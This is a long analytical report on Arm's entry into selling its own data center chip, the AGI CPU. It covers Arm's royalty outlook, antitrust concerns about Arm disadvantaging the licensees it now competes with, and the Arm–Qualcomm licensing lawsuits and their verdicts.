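Arm's GAAP net income fell by 45%, to $130 million, even though operating profit rose by 23%, to $201 million. The fall therefore came from items outside Arm's operations, a category that includes investment gains and losses and tax. Such items can also raise net income, as in the previous quarter, when operating profit was only $91 million but the half-year totals imply a net income of about $270 million (Arm, 2026). Operating profit is a better guide to what the chip project costs, and higher research and development spending is already holding it back. That spending rose by 24%, to $857 million, mainly because Arm had more employees and paid them more in shares.

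The weak royalties are a more serious problem than the fall in net income. In July Child guessed that royalties would grow by a percentage in the high teens in FY27, slightly less than the 20% a year in his long-term forecast. Arm's guidance for October to December implies royalties of about $750 million. To reach even 17% growth for the full year, Arm would need about $920 million between January and March 2027, 37% more than a year earlier. If royalties grew by 10% in that quarter, growth for the year would also be about 10%. After that, they would have to grow by about 23% a year to reach the $6.5 billion Arm expects in FY31.

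Child said in July that most of Arm's partners expected smartphone sales to recover and that growth should return to about 20% in FY28. He also expected extra licence revenue to make up for weak royalties in the meantime. It did in July to September, when licence revenue was about $100 million above Arm's expectations, though Arm can't count on customers signing early every quarter.

Investors seem to have given royalties more weight than the new chip. Arm's shares fell after the July results because of the smartphone outlook, according to ServerNews' *Arm объявила о растущем спросе на её процессор для ЦОД* (2026), although Arm had just reported stronger demand for the AGI CPU. They fell about 3.5% in after-hours trading in November, when Arm raised its chip forecast to as much as $2 billion. Goldman Sachs kept its sell rating, with a target price of $160. It said investors would be watching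 AGI CPU supply, the smartphone recovery and the royalty outlook.

Arm's next results are due on 3 February 2027, about a month into the quarter in which it plans to make its first commercial deliveries. In July it promised to give a much more detailed forecast of chip revenue and margins on that date.

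## How Arm could disadvantage licensees it competes with

The AGI CPU competes with processors that licensees build from Arm's designs. Arm still decides which designs those licensees can have, when they get them and what they pay, and it can now profit when a licensee struggles. Regulators examined this conflict of interest in 2021, when Nvidia was trying to buy Arm.

### The case against Nvidia's purchase

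In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm. Constantine Cannon's *FTC Seeks to Maintain the Neutrality of the Switzerland*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, explains that Arm was known as the "Switzerland" of semiconductors because it licensed its technology to more than a thousand companies and regularly received their sensitive business information. Another law firm's summary, Skadden's *FTC Sues to Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021), notes that Arm did not compete with Nvidia and put a lot of effort into supporting its licensees. But Nvidia competed with many of those licensees.

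In a later summary of the case, the FTC lists three markets where it expected harm: processors for driver-assistance systems in cars, networking processors for data centers, and Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies. The AGI CPU is an Arm-based CPU that cloud companies can buy. The FTC also alleged that Nvidia would see its rivals' confidential information and that Arm would have less reason to develop anything that conflicted with Nvidia's interests. British and European authorities had similar concerns and named further markets, according to WSGR's *FTC Sues NVIDIA to Block ARM Acquisition* (2021).

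In their *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm argued that Nvidia would have no reason to harm other CPU makers, because more competition among CPUs would help it sell more GPUs. They added that licensees could turn to x86 or RISC-V, the open instruction set, and that Arm's contracts already ruled out the conduct the FTC feared. Nvidia also offered eight commitments. Under these, an independent company would license Arm's designs, with firewalls to keep licensees' secrets from Nvidia. Licensees would get new designs at substantially the same time as Nvidia's own engineers, on nondiscriminatory terms and with the same technical support as before.

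The companies abandoned the deal two months later, so no judge ruled on the allegations and Nvidia's commitments lapsed. Arm can't use the argument about GPUs today because it has no accelerator business that gains when a rival sells a CPU, though it still earns a royalty on that CPU.

An authority can block a merger because of what the merged company would probably do later. But Arm entered the chip business with its own product, so an authority that objects now will generally need evidence of how Arm behaves.

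### Raising royalties at renewal

When a contract comes up for renewal, Arm can ask for a higher royalty from a licensee whose chip competes with its own. Selling chips can make the increase profitable for Arm even if the licensee loses many customers. Suppose the licensee sells 100 chips at $1,000 each and pays Arm $100 per chip. Arm raises the royalty to $150, the licensee raises its prices, and its sales fall to 60 chips. Arm's royalties drop from $10,000 to $9,000, so a company that only licensed designs would be worse off. But if ten of the 40 lost buyers choose Arm's chip instead, and Arm makes $400 on each, it makes $13,000 in total.

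Arm cannot do this quickly because existing contracts set the rates for most of the data center royalties it expects up to FY31. A large licensee can also threaten to move its next design to another architecture.

Arm has been raising royalty rates for years through Armv9 and compute subsystems, but the increases began before it had a chip to sell and also cover phone chips, which it does not make. There is no public evidence that it charges data center rivals more because of the AGI CPU. Discrimination would be hard to detect because the contracts are confidential, and a higher rate for one licensee would prove little by itself because terms have always varied. In their 2021 answer, Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm denied that all licensees got the same designs at the same time or on the same terms, and said Arm negotiated prices to maximise its own profits.

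### Refusing or narrowing a licence

Arm could refuse to license its next core to a competitor, but it would lose the royalties and fees from that licence, and other customers would wonder whether Arm would refuse them too. Many licensees also have subscriptions or long architecture licences that protect them for a while.

Arm might do better to narrow a licence than to refuse one. Licences already cover specified uses, so Arm could let a cloud company put a core in processors for its own data centers but not in chips it sells to others. Arm would keep nearly all its royalties from that company and stop it from selling chips that compete with the AGI CPU. The licensee might not object if it had no plans to sell chips.

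Competition law limits Arm's ability to refuse licenses to its competitors, though how far is uncertain. In the United States a company can usually choose whom it deals with, but courts have made exceptions where a dominant company ended a profitable arrangement to harm a rival. European law can also require a dominant company to supply something its competitors can't do without. Arm licensed its designs widely for more than three decades, so a sudden refusal would be riskier for it than for a company that had never licensed anything.

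The 2021 answer acknowledged that Arm does not always reach agreement with companies that want a licence. Arm's best-known attempt to end a licence, in its dispute with Qualcomm, began four years before the launch of the AGI CPU. No licensee appears to have said publicly that Arm has refused it a data center design since the launch.

### Keeping the newest cores for its own chips

Arm's chip team could start work on a new core months before licensees receive it. A processor that reaches the market six months before its rivals can win customers who then keep it for about five years. Arm would lose some royalties in those months, but far fewer than if it withheld the core altogether.

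Arm built the AGI CPU from CSS V3, which licensees could already use, so the chip did not get such a head start. Microsoft announced its Cobalt 200 processor, based on the same subsystem, in November 2025, four months before Arm launched the AGI CPU. Arm improved the subsystem for its own chip, but licensees can also design their own connections around Arm's cores.

In September 2026 Arm released a newer subsystem, CSS N4, to licensees before using it in any chip of its own. Arm's own chip still used V3 cores. Patrizio (2026), in *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU*, reports that CSS N4 supports the next generation of low-power memory, LPDDR6. Compared with the previous version, CSS N3, Arm claims up to twice the performance, 1.75 times the memory bandwidth and 1.25 times the performance per watt.

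This is good evidence that Arm isn't keeping all its new designs for itself, but CSS N4 isn't the design a licensee would most need to compete with the AGI CPU. Its N cores are designed for efficiency, while the AGI CPU uses V cores, which are designed for speed. The successor to V3 will be a better test if Arm uses it in the second-generation chip it plans to sample in 2027. Licensees would need the finished design well before those samples appear.

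The announcement date also doesn't show when Arm's chip team and its licensees each received the design files, or what they were told about future designs. Arm's engineers know about a core while they are designing it, and the company has often worked with selected licensees before a general release. Equal treatment would mean giving licensees a usable version when the chip team gets one, and telling them as much about later ones.

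### Delaying support and test tools

A licensee still needs Arm's help after signing a contract. If it uses an Arm core, it needs bug fixes and answers to technical questions. If it designs its own core, it needs the current specification and the tests that show whether the core runs Arm's instructions correctly. If a processor would sell for three years before a better one replaced it, a six-month delay would take away a sixth of that time, even if Arm eventually delivered everything it promised.

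If Arm wanted to hurt a licensee it competes with, it could provide slow support. The delays would look much like ordinary engineering trouble, and Arm would keep collecting royalties. Arm's contracts require it to provide support, but that obligation is harder to enforce than a fixed royalty rate such as 5%. However, licensees talk to one another, and engineers who noticed a pattern of delays would probably tell their managers to rely less on Arm.

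Qualcomm has accused Arm of failing to make deliveries that its architecture licence required. In October 2026 a Delaware jury found that Arm had breached a licence agreement and interfered in Qualcomm's relationship with Meta, but set damages at $2, according to Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*. Qualcomm first sued over the deliveries in April 2024, so the verdict does not show that Arm withheld help to protect the AGI CPU.

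### Using what licensees disclose

Arm's chip team would benefit from knowing how many cores a rival plans to use, when its processor will be ready and which customers it hopes to win. The team could then time Arm's own chip to arrive first or design it for customers the rival has neglected.

In 2021 Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm told the FTC that the complaint overstated how much licensees disclosed. They said that licensees shared information voluntarily and that Arm could include confidentiality terms when a licensee required them. But Arm admitted that it considered what licensees told it about technology when planning its research.

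Licensees have less choice about sending royalty reports than about sharing roadmaps. When a royalty is a percentage of the chip's price, Arm has to know how many chips the licensee shipped and what it charged for them. A competitor would normally have to guess both. The reports arrive after the sale, so they reveal less about future products than a roadmap does, but they show which products sell well and how much room Arm has to undercut them.

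A licensee could sue Arm for breaching a confidentiality clause, but it would have trouble proving that Arm's engineers had used its information instead of reaching the same idea independently. There is no public evidence that the AGI CPU's designers used licensees' secrets. Licensees can protect themselves by telling Arm less, but then Arm's next core may suit their plans less well. Arm would also lose some of the information that makes its designs useful.

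### When harming a rival pays

All these methods can reduce a licensee's sales. Arm gains only if its profit from the buyers who switch to its chip exceeds the royalties it loses. Many buyers will instead choose another licensee's chip, on which Arm still collects a royalty, or an x86 chip, on which it gets nothing.

Suppose a licensee that pays Arm a 10% royalty loses 100 sales of a $1,000 chip. Other licensees pay the same royalty, and Arm makes $400 on each of its own chips, which also sell for $1,000.

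| Buyers who choose Arm's chip | Another licensee's chip | x86 | Profit on Arm's chips | Royalties lost | Net result for Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60 | $4,000 | $7,000 | −$3,000 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | $8,000 | $7,000 | +$1,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | $8,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | $16,000 | $7,000 | +$9,000 |

Harming the rival is profitable for Arm when *a* × $400 is greater than (1 − *b*) × $100, where *a* is the share of lost buyers who choose Arm's chip and *b* is the share who choose another licensee's. If 30% go to other licensees, Arm needs more than 17.5% of the lost buyers. At a 5% royalty, Arm would lose less royalty income and would need more than 8.75%.

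The cloud companies are poor targets by this measure. Arm isn't counting on Amazon, Google or Microsoft to buy AGI CPUs. If one of them had trouble with its Arm-based processor, it would probably buy more from Intel or AMD. Some of its cloud customers might move to Oracle, which plans to offer the AGI CPU, but switching clouds is a lot of work.

Arm has more to gain from harming companies that sell processors to others, such as Nvidia with Vera, because their customers are the most likely to consider the AGI CPU. But it has fewer ways to harm them. Nvidia designed Vera's cores itself, and Qualcomm also designs its own, so withholding a Neoverse core would not stop either company. Arm would instead have to use licence terms, test tools or access to new versions of the instruction set. Both companies also use Arm's technology in other products, and a serious dispute could put the royalties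 from those products at risk.

Arm has little to gain now from disadvantaging licensees, because customers already want more AGI CPUs than it can deliver. If Arm won a customer from Nvidia next year, it might have no chips to sell that customer, or would have to take them from another buyer. It could raise its price but could not sell many more chips. Arm will be more tempted if supply improves in 2028 and 2029, as it expects, if its margin reaches 50%, and as old contracts expire. Fair treatment of licensees in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how Arm will treat them in 2030.

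### Could Arm's chip help its licensees?

Arm earns money whether a customer buys its chip or a licensee's, but it gains most when the sale replaces an x86 processor. If 100 customers buy the AGI CPU, and 80 of them would otherwise have bought x86, Arm makes $32,000 from those 80 without taking a sale from any licensee. The other 20, who would have bought a licensee's chip, bring in $8,000 but cost Arm $2,000 in royalties. Arm therefore has good reason to aim its marketing at Intel's and AMD's customers.

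A complete chip from Arm can also be cheaper than a licensee's. Suppose Arm and a licensee each pay $600 to make a similar processor, and the price falls to $700. The licensee pays a $70 royalty and keeps $30, which has to cover its engineers. Arm pays no royalty and keeps $100. Arm could sell at that price to a customer who would otherwise buy an x86 processor, and both Arm and the customer would benefit.

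Arm's advantage over the licensee is smaller than it looks. If Arm takes a $700 sale from the licensee, it loses the $70 royalty, so it gains only $30, the same profit the licensee would have made. A careful manager at Arm would count that loss and would not undercut licensees just because Arm pays itself no royalty, but a manager whose bonus depended only on chip sales might well undercut them.

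At $700, the licensee's $30 per chip may still not pay for its next design. Arm's entry can therefore hurt the licensee even if Arm treats it fairly in every contract. Competition law generally protects buyers' access to good products at low prices, so an authority might see Arm's entry as a benefit unless Arm later raised prices because the licensee had left the market.

### What happened when other platform owners entered

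Intel faced a similar conflict in personal computers, where it sold the processor and relied on other companies to make many of the products used with it. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) found that Intel believed it could not enter all the markets for these products itself, so it needed many other companies to invest in them. Those companies had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested. Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to convince them that it would not.

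Licensees' fear of unfair treatment can do damage even if Arm never treats them unfairly. A licensee that expects Arm to raise its royalty after a product succeeds may decide not to develop the product, and Arm then loses the royalty. To prevent this, Arm has to make promises that would be costly or difficult to break.

Arm shows few signs of separating its licensing from its chip sales, a step that might reassure licensees. Awad's team both licenses data center designs and sells the AGI CPU. According to Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026), its quarterly report for April to June, the company operates as a single segment, and Haas reviews results for the company as a whole. This describes Arm's accounting and does not rule out internal barriers around licensees' secrets. Still, it is much less separation than Nvidia offered in 2021, when it proposed an independent licensing company.

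Two studies of Google's Android show that partners can respond in different ways when a company starts competing with them. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around the time Google entered the photography app market in 2015, and found that its entry was associated with a substantial increase in innovation by other developers. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* found that developers who faced the threat of Google's entry changed what they worked on and how they earned money from it. Some may have moved into less lucrative areas, though the study also suggests that Google's entry may have reduced wasteful duplication.

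The Intel study is closer to Arm's case, because hardware companies have to invest long before they earn anything. An app developer can release an update within weeks, while a chip designer may need years to switch away from Arm. Android developers also don't pay Google a royalty on every phone. The app studies mainly show that a platform owner's entry does not necessarily reduce its partners' innovation. They are a poor guide to how much Nvidia or Amazon will invest in future Arm processors.

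### Complaints and inquiries since 2025

Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Qualcomm had filed confidential complaints against Arm with the FTC, the European Commission and the Korea Fair Trade Commission. Qualcomm argued that Arm was restricting access to its technology after more than 20 years of open licensing. Arm called the allegations a desperate attempt to distract from the two companies' commercial dispute. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that South Korean officials had visited Arm's office in Seoul as part of an inquiry into its licensing.

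In May 2026, less than two months after the launch, Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the FTC was looking into whether Arm was trying to illegally monopolise parts of the semiconductor market. The FTC reportedly wanted to know whether Arm would refuse to license its CPU designs or lower the quality of the licences. Reuters' *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026) relayed that the FTC had told Arm to preserve documents and that Arm had declined to comment.

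The FTC's 2021 complaint is a public document, but the 2026 inquiry is known only from press reports. Neither the European Commission nor the Korean authority appears to have announced formal charges or a decision against Arm. In its July quarterly report, Arm says it may face government investigations in the ordinary course of business, but it does not name any. It adds that management does not expect any pending legal matter to have a material effect. A company can leave out an inquiry it considers immaterial, so the omission does not contradict the press reports.

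The same document mentions Qualcomm's lawsuit, which includes claims that Arm harmed competition. Arm disputes them and says it will defend itself vigorously. Qualcomm is a competitor with money at stake, and its complaints are not findings by a regulator. But the FTC raised very similar concerns about Nvidia in 2021, long before Qualcomm complained about Arm.

A case against Arm could depend heavily on how the FTC defines the market. Arm had sold almost no data center processors when the reported inquiry began, and it competes with Intel and AMD, so it has no monopoly in data center CPUs as a whole. In 2021, however, the FTC treated Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies as a separate market, which excluded the x86 chips that Intel and AMD sell. Every company in that market needs the instruction set Arm controls. The FTC could also look at the market for licensing CPU designs, where Arm is much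 stronger than in finished chips.

Arm may find it harder to use the defence it made in 2021, when it joined Nvidia and SoftBank in arguing that Arm's licensees had "repeatedly failed to find meaningful traction in datacenter" and that x86 had a far larger base of software. Arm now says that its architecture runs more than half of the servers at the leading hyperscalers. These companies can still buy x86 processors, but they have spent years building Arm-based ones, and replacing those would cost much more than in 2021.

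## Qualcomm's lawsuit over its Arm licence

Qualcomm and Arm have fought two lawsuits in a federal court in Delaware. The cases have revealed more about an Arm licence than any regulator has. Arm brought the first in 2022 to stop Qualcomm from using processor cores it had obtained by buying another company. Qualcomm brought the second in 2024, accusing Arm of withholding test tools that Qualcomm was entitled to under its licence. Both began before Arm had a chip to sell, although evidence from the first trial showed that Arm's executives were already discussing one.

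### Two licences for the same cores

Former Apple engineers founded Nuvia in 2019 to design server processors with their own Arm-compatible cores. Qualcomm bought the company in 2021 for $1.4 billion, and Nuvia's engineers continued their work there. Qualcomm now sells laptop and phone processors with custom cores called Oryon. Arm says these cores contain technology developed under Nuvia's licence.

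Nuvia and Qualcomm each had an architecture licence, but Nuvia's set higher royalty rates. Qualcomm believed that its own licence covered Nuvia's cores once it owned them, while Arm wanted new terms. In August 2022, Arm announced that it was suing for breach of contract and trademark infringement, and seeking a court order to destroy certain Nuvia designs (Arm, 2022). Arm said that its licences normally cannot be transferred without its consent, that Nuvia's had therefore ended in March 2022, and that Qualcomm had no right to continue work done under them.

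Arm had a commercial reason to insist on consent. It can offer a start-up different terms from those it gives a large chip maker, and those terms have little effect if the chip maker can buy the start-up and move its designs to a cheaper contract. Qualcomm answered that Arm had licensed an instruction set to Nuvia, while Nuvia's engineers had designed the cores. It argued that it already had the right to design cores for that instruction set, regardless of where its engineers had started the work.

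The dispute began over $50 million in royalties, according to *Arm’s high-stakes licensing suit against Qualcomm ends in mistrial* (2024). A small difference in royalty rates can produce that sum. If Qualcomm sold 50 million processors at $100 each, one extra percentage point would cost it $50 million.

Qualcomm hoped to save money by replacing Arm's ready-made cores with its own, because Arm charges less for the instruction set alone than for a finished core. *Qualcomm wins a legal battle over Arm chip licensing* (Roth, 2024) reports that Qualcomm projected savings of up to $1.4 billion a year on payments to Arm. At that rate, the purchase of Nuvia would have paid for itself in a year, not counting the cost of the engineers. The projection probably assumed that Arm's prices or Qualcomm's sales would rise a lot, since $1.4 billion is more than half of the royalties Arm collected from all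 its customers in FY26.

If Arm had won everything it asked for, Qualcomm might have had to withdraw its Oryon processors and go back to Arm's cores at the higher royalty.

### The first trial and the appeal

The trial opened on 16 December 2024, and the jury had to answer three questions. Qualcomm's quarterly report for April to June (Qualcomm, 2026) describes the jury's answers and how the judge later ruled on them.

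| Question | Jury, 20 December 2024 | Final judgment, 30 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nuvia breach its architecture licence? | No agreement | Judgment for Nuvia |
| Did Qualcomm breach Nuvia's licence? | No | Upheld |
| Does Qualcomm's own licence cover its CPUs that include Nuvia designs? | Yes | Upheld |

The third answer mattered most to Qualcomm's business because it allowed the company to keep selling Oryon processors under its existing contract. Qualcomm (2024) said the jury had "vindicated" its right to innovate, but Roth reports that Judge Maryellen Noreika said neither side had won a clear victory.

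Two pieces of evidence help explain the result. Thurrott's *Arm Was All Bark, No Bite in Battle with Qualcomm* says Qualcomm's licence covers "work done by itself and others", and "others" could naturally be read to include engineers at a company Qualcomm later buys. ABI Research's *Qualcomm Secures a Key Win in a Trial Against Arm* (2024) gives more weight to technical testimony from an expert witness, Dr. Annavaram, who told the jury that only 1% of the code describing Arm's circuits matched the actual cores. This supported Qualcomm's argument that a company with an architecture licence does nearly all the design work itself.

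Arm asked Noreika to overturn the jury's two answers against it. She refused, and also ruled for Qualcomm on the question that had deadlocked the jury. *Qualcomm Wins Decisive Post-Trial Victory in High-Profile Licensing Dispute Against Arm*, written by Qualcomm's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, says she granted judgment as a matter of law, which a judge does when no reasonable jury could have found for the other side on the evidence. Arm therefore lost its chance to put that question to a second jury.

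Reuters' *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025) reported the plan the same day, and Arm filed its notice of appeal on 1 October 2025. No appeals court decision was public by early December 2026. If the court sends the case back, Arm could renew its demand that Qualcomm stop using the technology and destroy it. In its report for the quarter to June 2026, Qualcomm called a loss in its legal disputes possible but not probable, and had set aside no money for one.

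### Test tools and a threat to end the licence

Qualcomm filed its own suit on 18 April 2024, eight months before the first trial. It alleged that Arm had failed to deliver materials that the architecture licence required. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* identifies these materials as software patches and processor verification tools, including parts of the Arm Compliance Kit.

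To check a new core with such a kit, engineers run a large set of test programs and compare the results with the correct ones. When a test fails, either the core or the test has a fault. If Arm has corrected a faulty test but not sent the correction, the licensee's engineers can spend weeks looking for a fault in a core that works. A fault they miss in the core could make ordinary programs crash after the chip is on sale.

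Arm's view of Qualcomm's requests became clear on 22 October 2024, when it sent a formal notice that Qualcomm was in breach of its architecture licence. According to Qualcomm's quarterly report, the notice gave three grounds:

- Qualcomm was marketing products whose CPUs, Arm said, used Nuvia's designs.
- It was asking Arm for support and verification for more such products.
- It had sued Arm for breach of the licence.

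Arm said it could end the licence if Qualcomm did not correct the alleged breaches within 60 days. Qualcomm could hardly have complied without giving up its newest processors and its lawsuit. The period ran out on 21 December, the day after the jury found that Qualcomm's licence covered the cores. On 8 January 2025 Arm withdrew the notice and said it had no current plan to end the licence, but reserved its rights while the litigation continued.

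Arm's threat to terminate Qualcomm's licence could harm Qualcomm even though Arm never carried it out. Companies plan products and software around a processor years ahead, so they may hesitate to choose one if its supplier could lose the right to sell it. Qualcomm alleged that Arm had leaked the threat to the press, and on the first day of the December 2024 trial Qualcomm added claims about both the attempted termination and the publicity.

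Qualcomm widened the case twice more. In June 2025 it accused Arm of failing to offer licences at commercially reasonable prices under a separate agreement covering Arm-designed cores. On 30 March 2026 it added a claim that Arm had not negotiated certain terms of the architecture licence in good faith. Arm had launched the AGI CPU six days earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that the launch prompted the claim.

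Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026), a Reuters story from the start of the second trial, summarises Arm's defence. Arm denied breaching the contract and said the chip deals Qualcomm claimed to have lost were speculative. It also argued that Qualcomm could not claim damages for a leak because Qualcomm had itself leaked details of antitrust investigations into Arm.

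### The verdict of October 2026

After a five-day trial, the jury found on 13 October 2026 that Arm had breached the architecture licence and had intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. It awarded Qualcomm $1 for each finding and rejected its other four claims, as EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026) reports.

These are nominal damages, which a jury awards when one party has violated another's rights but the injured party has not proved a measurable loss. The award doesn't mean that the jury thought the breach trivial, and it doesn't support Qualcomm's account of its losses from Arm's conduct.

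At the trial Qualcomm also accused Arm of refusing to offer commercially reasonable licensing terms. The jury found a breach only of the architecture licence, so this complaint about prices under the other agreement seems to have failed.

Both companies declared victory. Qualcomm said the verdict confirmed the breach, which could let it invoke a clause freeing it from royalties for five years, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026). Arm could point to the four claims it had defeated and to the size of the award, since it had argued throughout that Qualcomm had not proved significant financial harm. Arm's shares fell by 1%.

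Arm's reading better describes the money decided so far, while Qualcomm's better describes the money still in dispute. Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2*, which summarises an EE Times article, overstated the verdict by describing it as safeguarding Qualcomm's custom processors. Qualcomm's right to sell those processors depends on the 2024 verdict and the 2025 judgment, which Arm's appeal could still overturn.

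### What was Qualcomm negotiating with Meta?

Meta became the first customer for Arm's own server chip, but the reports of the trial do not establish that Arm drove Qualcomm away from Meta and then took the order. Reuters wrote before the trial that, according to Qualcomm, the leak had damaged negotiations for "a chip deal" with Meta, but did not say what kind of chip. EE Times summarised the jury's finding as interference with the commercialisation of Oryon CPUs. That suggests a processor with Qualcomm's own cores, but Qualcomm has used or planned Oryon for several kinds of product, and Meta also makes headsets and smart glasses with Qualcomm chips.

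The dates make a server chip plausible. *Jury finds Arm guilty in licensing breach* (Diaz, 2026) places the interference in 2024, and Arm sent its threat that October. Less than four months later, the Financial Times reported that Arm had secured Meta as a customer for its own chip. Qualcomm has since announced a server CPU too.

Even if the negotiations were about a server processor, the verdict would not show that Qualcomm would have won the order without the leak. The jury put no substantial value on any lost business. Meta could also have bought from both companies, as it does not rely on one supplier. Arm notes that Meta has agreed to use tens of millions of cores in Amazon's Graviton5 processors. The jury did find that Arm intentionally interfered in a licensee's dealings with a company that later became Arm's most important chip customer.

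### Five years without royalties

The largest sum in the case is the royalties that Qualcomm wants to stop paying Arm for up to five years, under a clause in its licence. Before the trial, Judge Noreika was considering whether to strike the clause, which would have limited Qualcomm to ordinary damages. After the verdict, she still had to decide whether Qualcomm could stop paying, and no ruling had become public by early December 2026.

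Reuters reported that the payments could be worth billions of dollars. Qualcomm's royalties are confidential, but even $2 billion over five years would be $400 million a year, about 15% of all the royalties Arm received in FY26. Nearly all of that would come out of profit. Over two years Arm would lose $800 million, more than the $700 million of gross profit it could make on its first $2 billion of chip sales at a 35% margin.

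Either company could use the $1 award to support its case. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract term that imposes a penalty out of proportion to any loss the breach was likely to cause, and Arm can argue that billions of dollars for a breach worth $1 is such a penalty. Qualcomm can reply that late test tools do real harm that is very hard to measure, which is why two large companies agreed on a remedy in advance.

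Noreika also has to decide, without a jury, whether Arm negotiated in good faith over the next version of its technology. Arm has to supply new versions under an architecture licence, but the companies evidently still have to agree on some of the terms. If Arm can make those terms unattractive, Qualcomm could keep its licence, which runs through 2033, and still fall behind competitors that have the newer technology.

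Once Noreika enters a final judgment, either company can appeal, so the second case may last as long as the first.

### How well the contract protected Qualcomm

Qualcomm's contract protected what mattered most to it. Arm tried to make Qualcomm give up its cores and then threatened to end its licence, but Qualcomm kept both and went on selling its processors. Other companies with long-term architecture licences can take some confidence from this if their contracts are equally broad. However, the words "itself and others" come from Qualcomm's licence. Arm may have written other licences more narrowly, and it can also try to narrow them at renewal.

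The courts were much less useful for getting Arm to deliver on time. Almost 30 months passed between Qualcomm's complaint about the test tools and the verdict, and a licensee that waited that long would miss about two yearly generations of processors. The jury then awarded $1 for the breach, which would not deter a supplier that might gain from a competitor's delay. The clause suspending royalties would be a strong deterrent. If Noreika enforces it, other licensees will have good reason to ask for something similar in their next contracts, though Arm will have equally good reason to refuse.

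Qualcomm could also afford the litigation. Its revenue between April and June 2026 was $9.9 billion, nearly eight times Arm's, and it paid for two trials while continuing to develop the disputed cores. A start-up in Nuvia's position probably could not have afforded this. Arm regarded Nuvia's licence as ended, but Qualcomm's own licence covered the cores. A buyer without a suitable architecture licence might have needed new terms from Arm before it could use them. Founders of similar start-ups therefore have fewer possible buyers, and Arm has some influence over who those buyers are.

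Amazon and other cloud companies that use Arm's cores have less need for a test kit. They need Arm to offer the next core on time and at an acceptable price. Qualcomm's complaint about prices was the closest to this concern, and the jury seems to have rejected it. The claim about good-faith negotiation is also relevant, but Noreika's decision will depend on what Qualcomm's contract requires.

The case also can't show how Arm treats licensees now that it sells chips, because the dispute over Nuvia gave Arm a motive unrelated to protecting its own chips. Other licensees have not brought comparable cases to trial, but that is weak evidence that Arm treats them well, because a smaller company with the same complaint might decide not to sue a supplier it would still need for its next processor.

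## What licensees have done since the launch

Qualcomm was in court with Arm long before Arm sold chips. For the other large licensees, the best public evidence of their reaction is what they have built, bought and announced since the launch in March 2026. None of them has said it will leave Arm because of the AGI CPU, and most have expanded their Arm-based products. However, they made most of those plans before the launch. If a licensee decided in April 2026 to leave, outsiders might not know for years.

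Licensees that sell server processors face the most direct competition, because Arm wants to sell to the same buyers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are less exposed, since they use their processors in their own data centers and rent out the computing.

| Licensee | Newest Arm-based server CPU | How customers get it | Announced purchases of the AGI CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Vera | Buy it | None |
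| Qualcomm | Dragonfly C1000 (planned) | Buy it | None |
| Amazon | Graviton5 | Rent it | None |
| Google | Axion | Rent it | None |
| Microsoft | Cobalt 200 | Rent it | None |

### Nvidia now sells a rival CPU

Nvidia used to sell its CPUs mainly as companions to its accelerators. According to Arm's transcript of its investor session, Haas recalled that Huang had predicted a week before Arm's launch that Nvidia's Vera CPU would be a multibillion-dollar business. Vera would then be at least comparable in size to the AGI CPU, from which Arm hopes to earn up to $2 billion over two fiscal years.

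According to Arm's transcript of the July results call, Haas said Vera delivers up to 50% more performance than comparable x86 systems and twice the energy efficiency. He had reason to praise a competitor's chip, because Arm collects a royalty on it. Nvidia's rate is confidential, but at 3%, for example, $1 billion of Vera sales would bring Arm $30 million. If Arm sold $1 billion of its own chips at a 35% margin, it would make $350 million of gross profit. Arm would clearly prefer to make the sale itself, but while it is short of chips, many of Nvidia's sales take no business from it.

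Nvidia also decides which other companies' processors may use NVLink, which Arm may need. An AGI CPU can direct Nvidia's accelerators over PCIe, but NVLink is much faster. When Nvidia introduced its NVLink Fusion program in 2025, it named Fujitsu and Qualcomm as makers of CPUs that could connect this way. Arm has not announced an AGI CPU with NVLink. Control over access gives Nvidia some leverage if the two companies have a dispute over licensing, though Nvidia also benefits from the program because it can sell accelerators to customers who prefer another company's CPU.

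Nvidia has meanwhile become a bigger Arm customer in personal computers. Its RTX Spark, a PC platform for running AI agents locally, uses one of Arm's compute subsystems, for which Arm charges its higher royalty rate. Nvidia must have chosen that design well before the March 2026 launch, but it still went ahead with the product afterward.

### Qualcomm and the smaller sellers of server chips

Qualcomm's plan for the Dragonfly C1000, a CPU for AI data centers, was public by July 2026. Haas cited it on the July call as further evidence that the industry was moving to Arm. Arm and Qualcomm met in court again less than three months later.

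Qualcomm still plans to build server processors for Arm's instruction set, despite the lawsuit and Arm's own chip. It may not have chosen Arm freely, because it already had an architecture licence that runs through 2033 and a team that designs Arm-compatible cores. Using another instruction set would have delayed the product considerably. If the judge lets Qualcomm suspend royalties, it might also sell its first Dragonfly chips without paying Arm anything.

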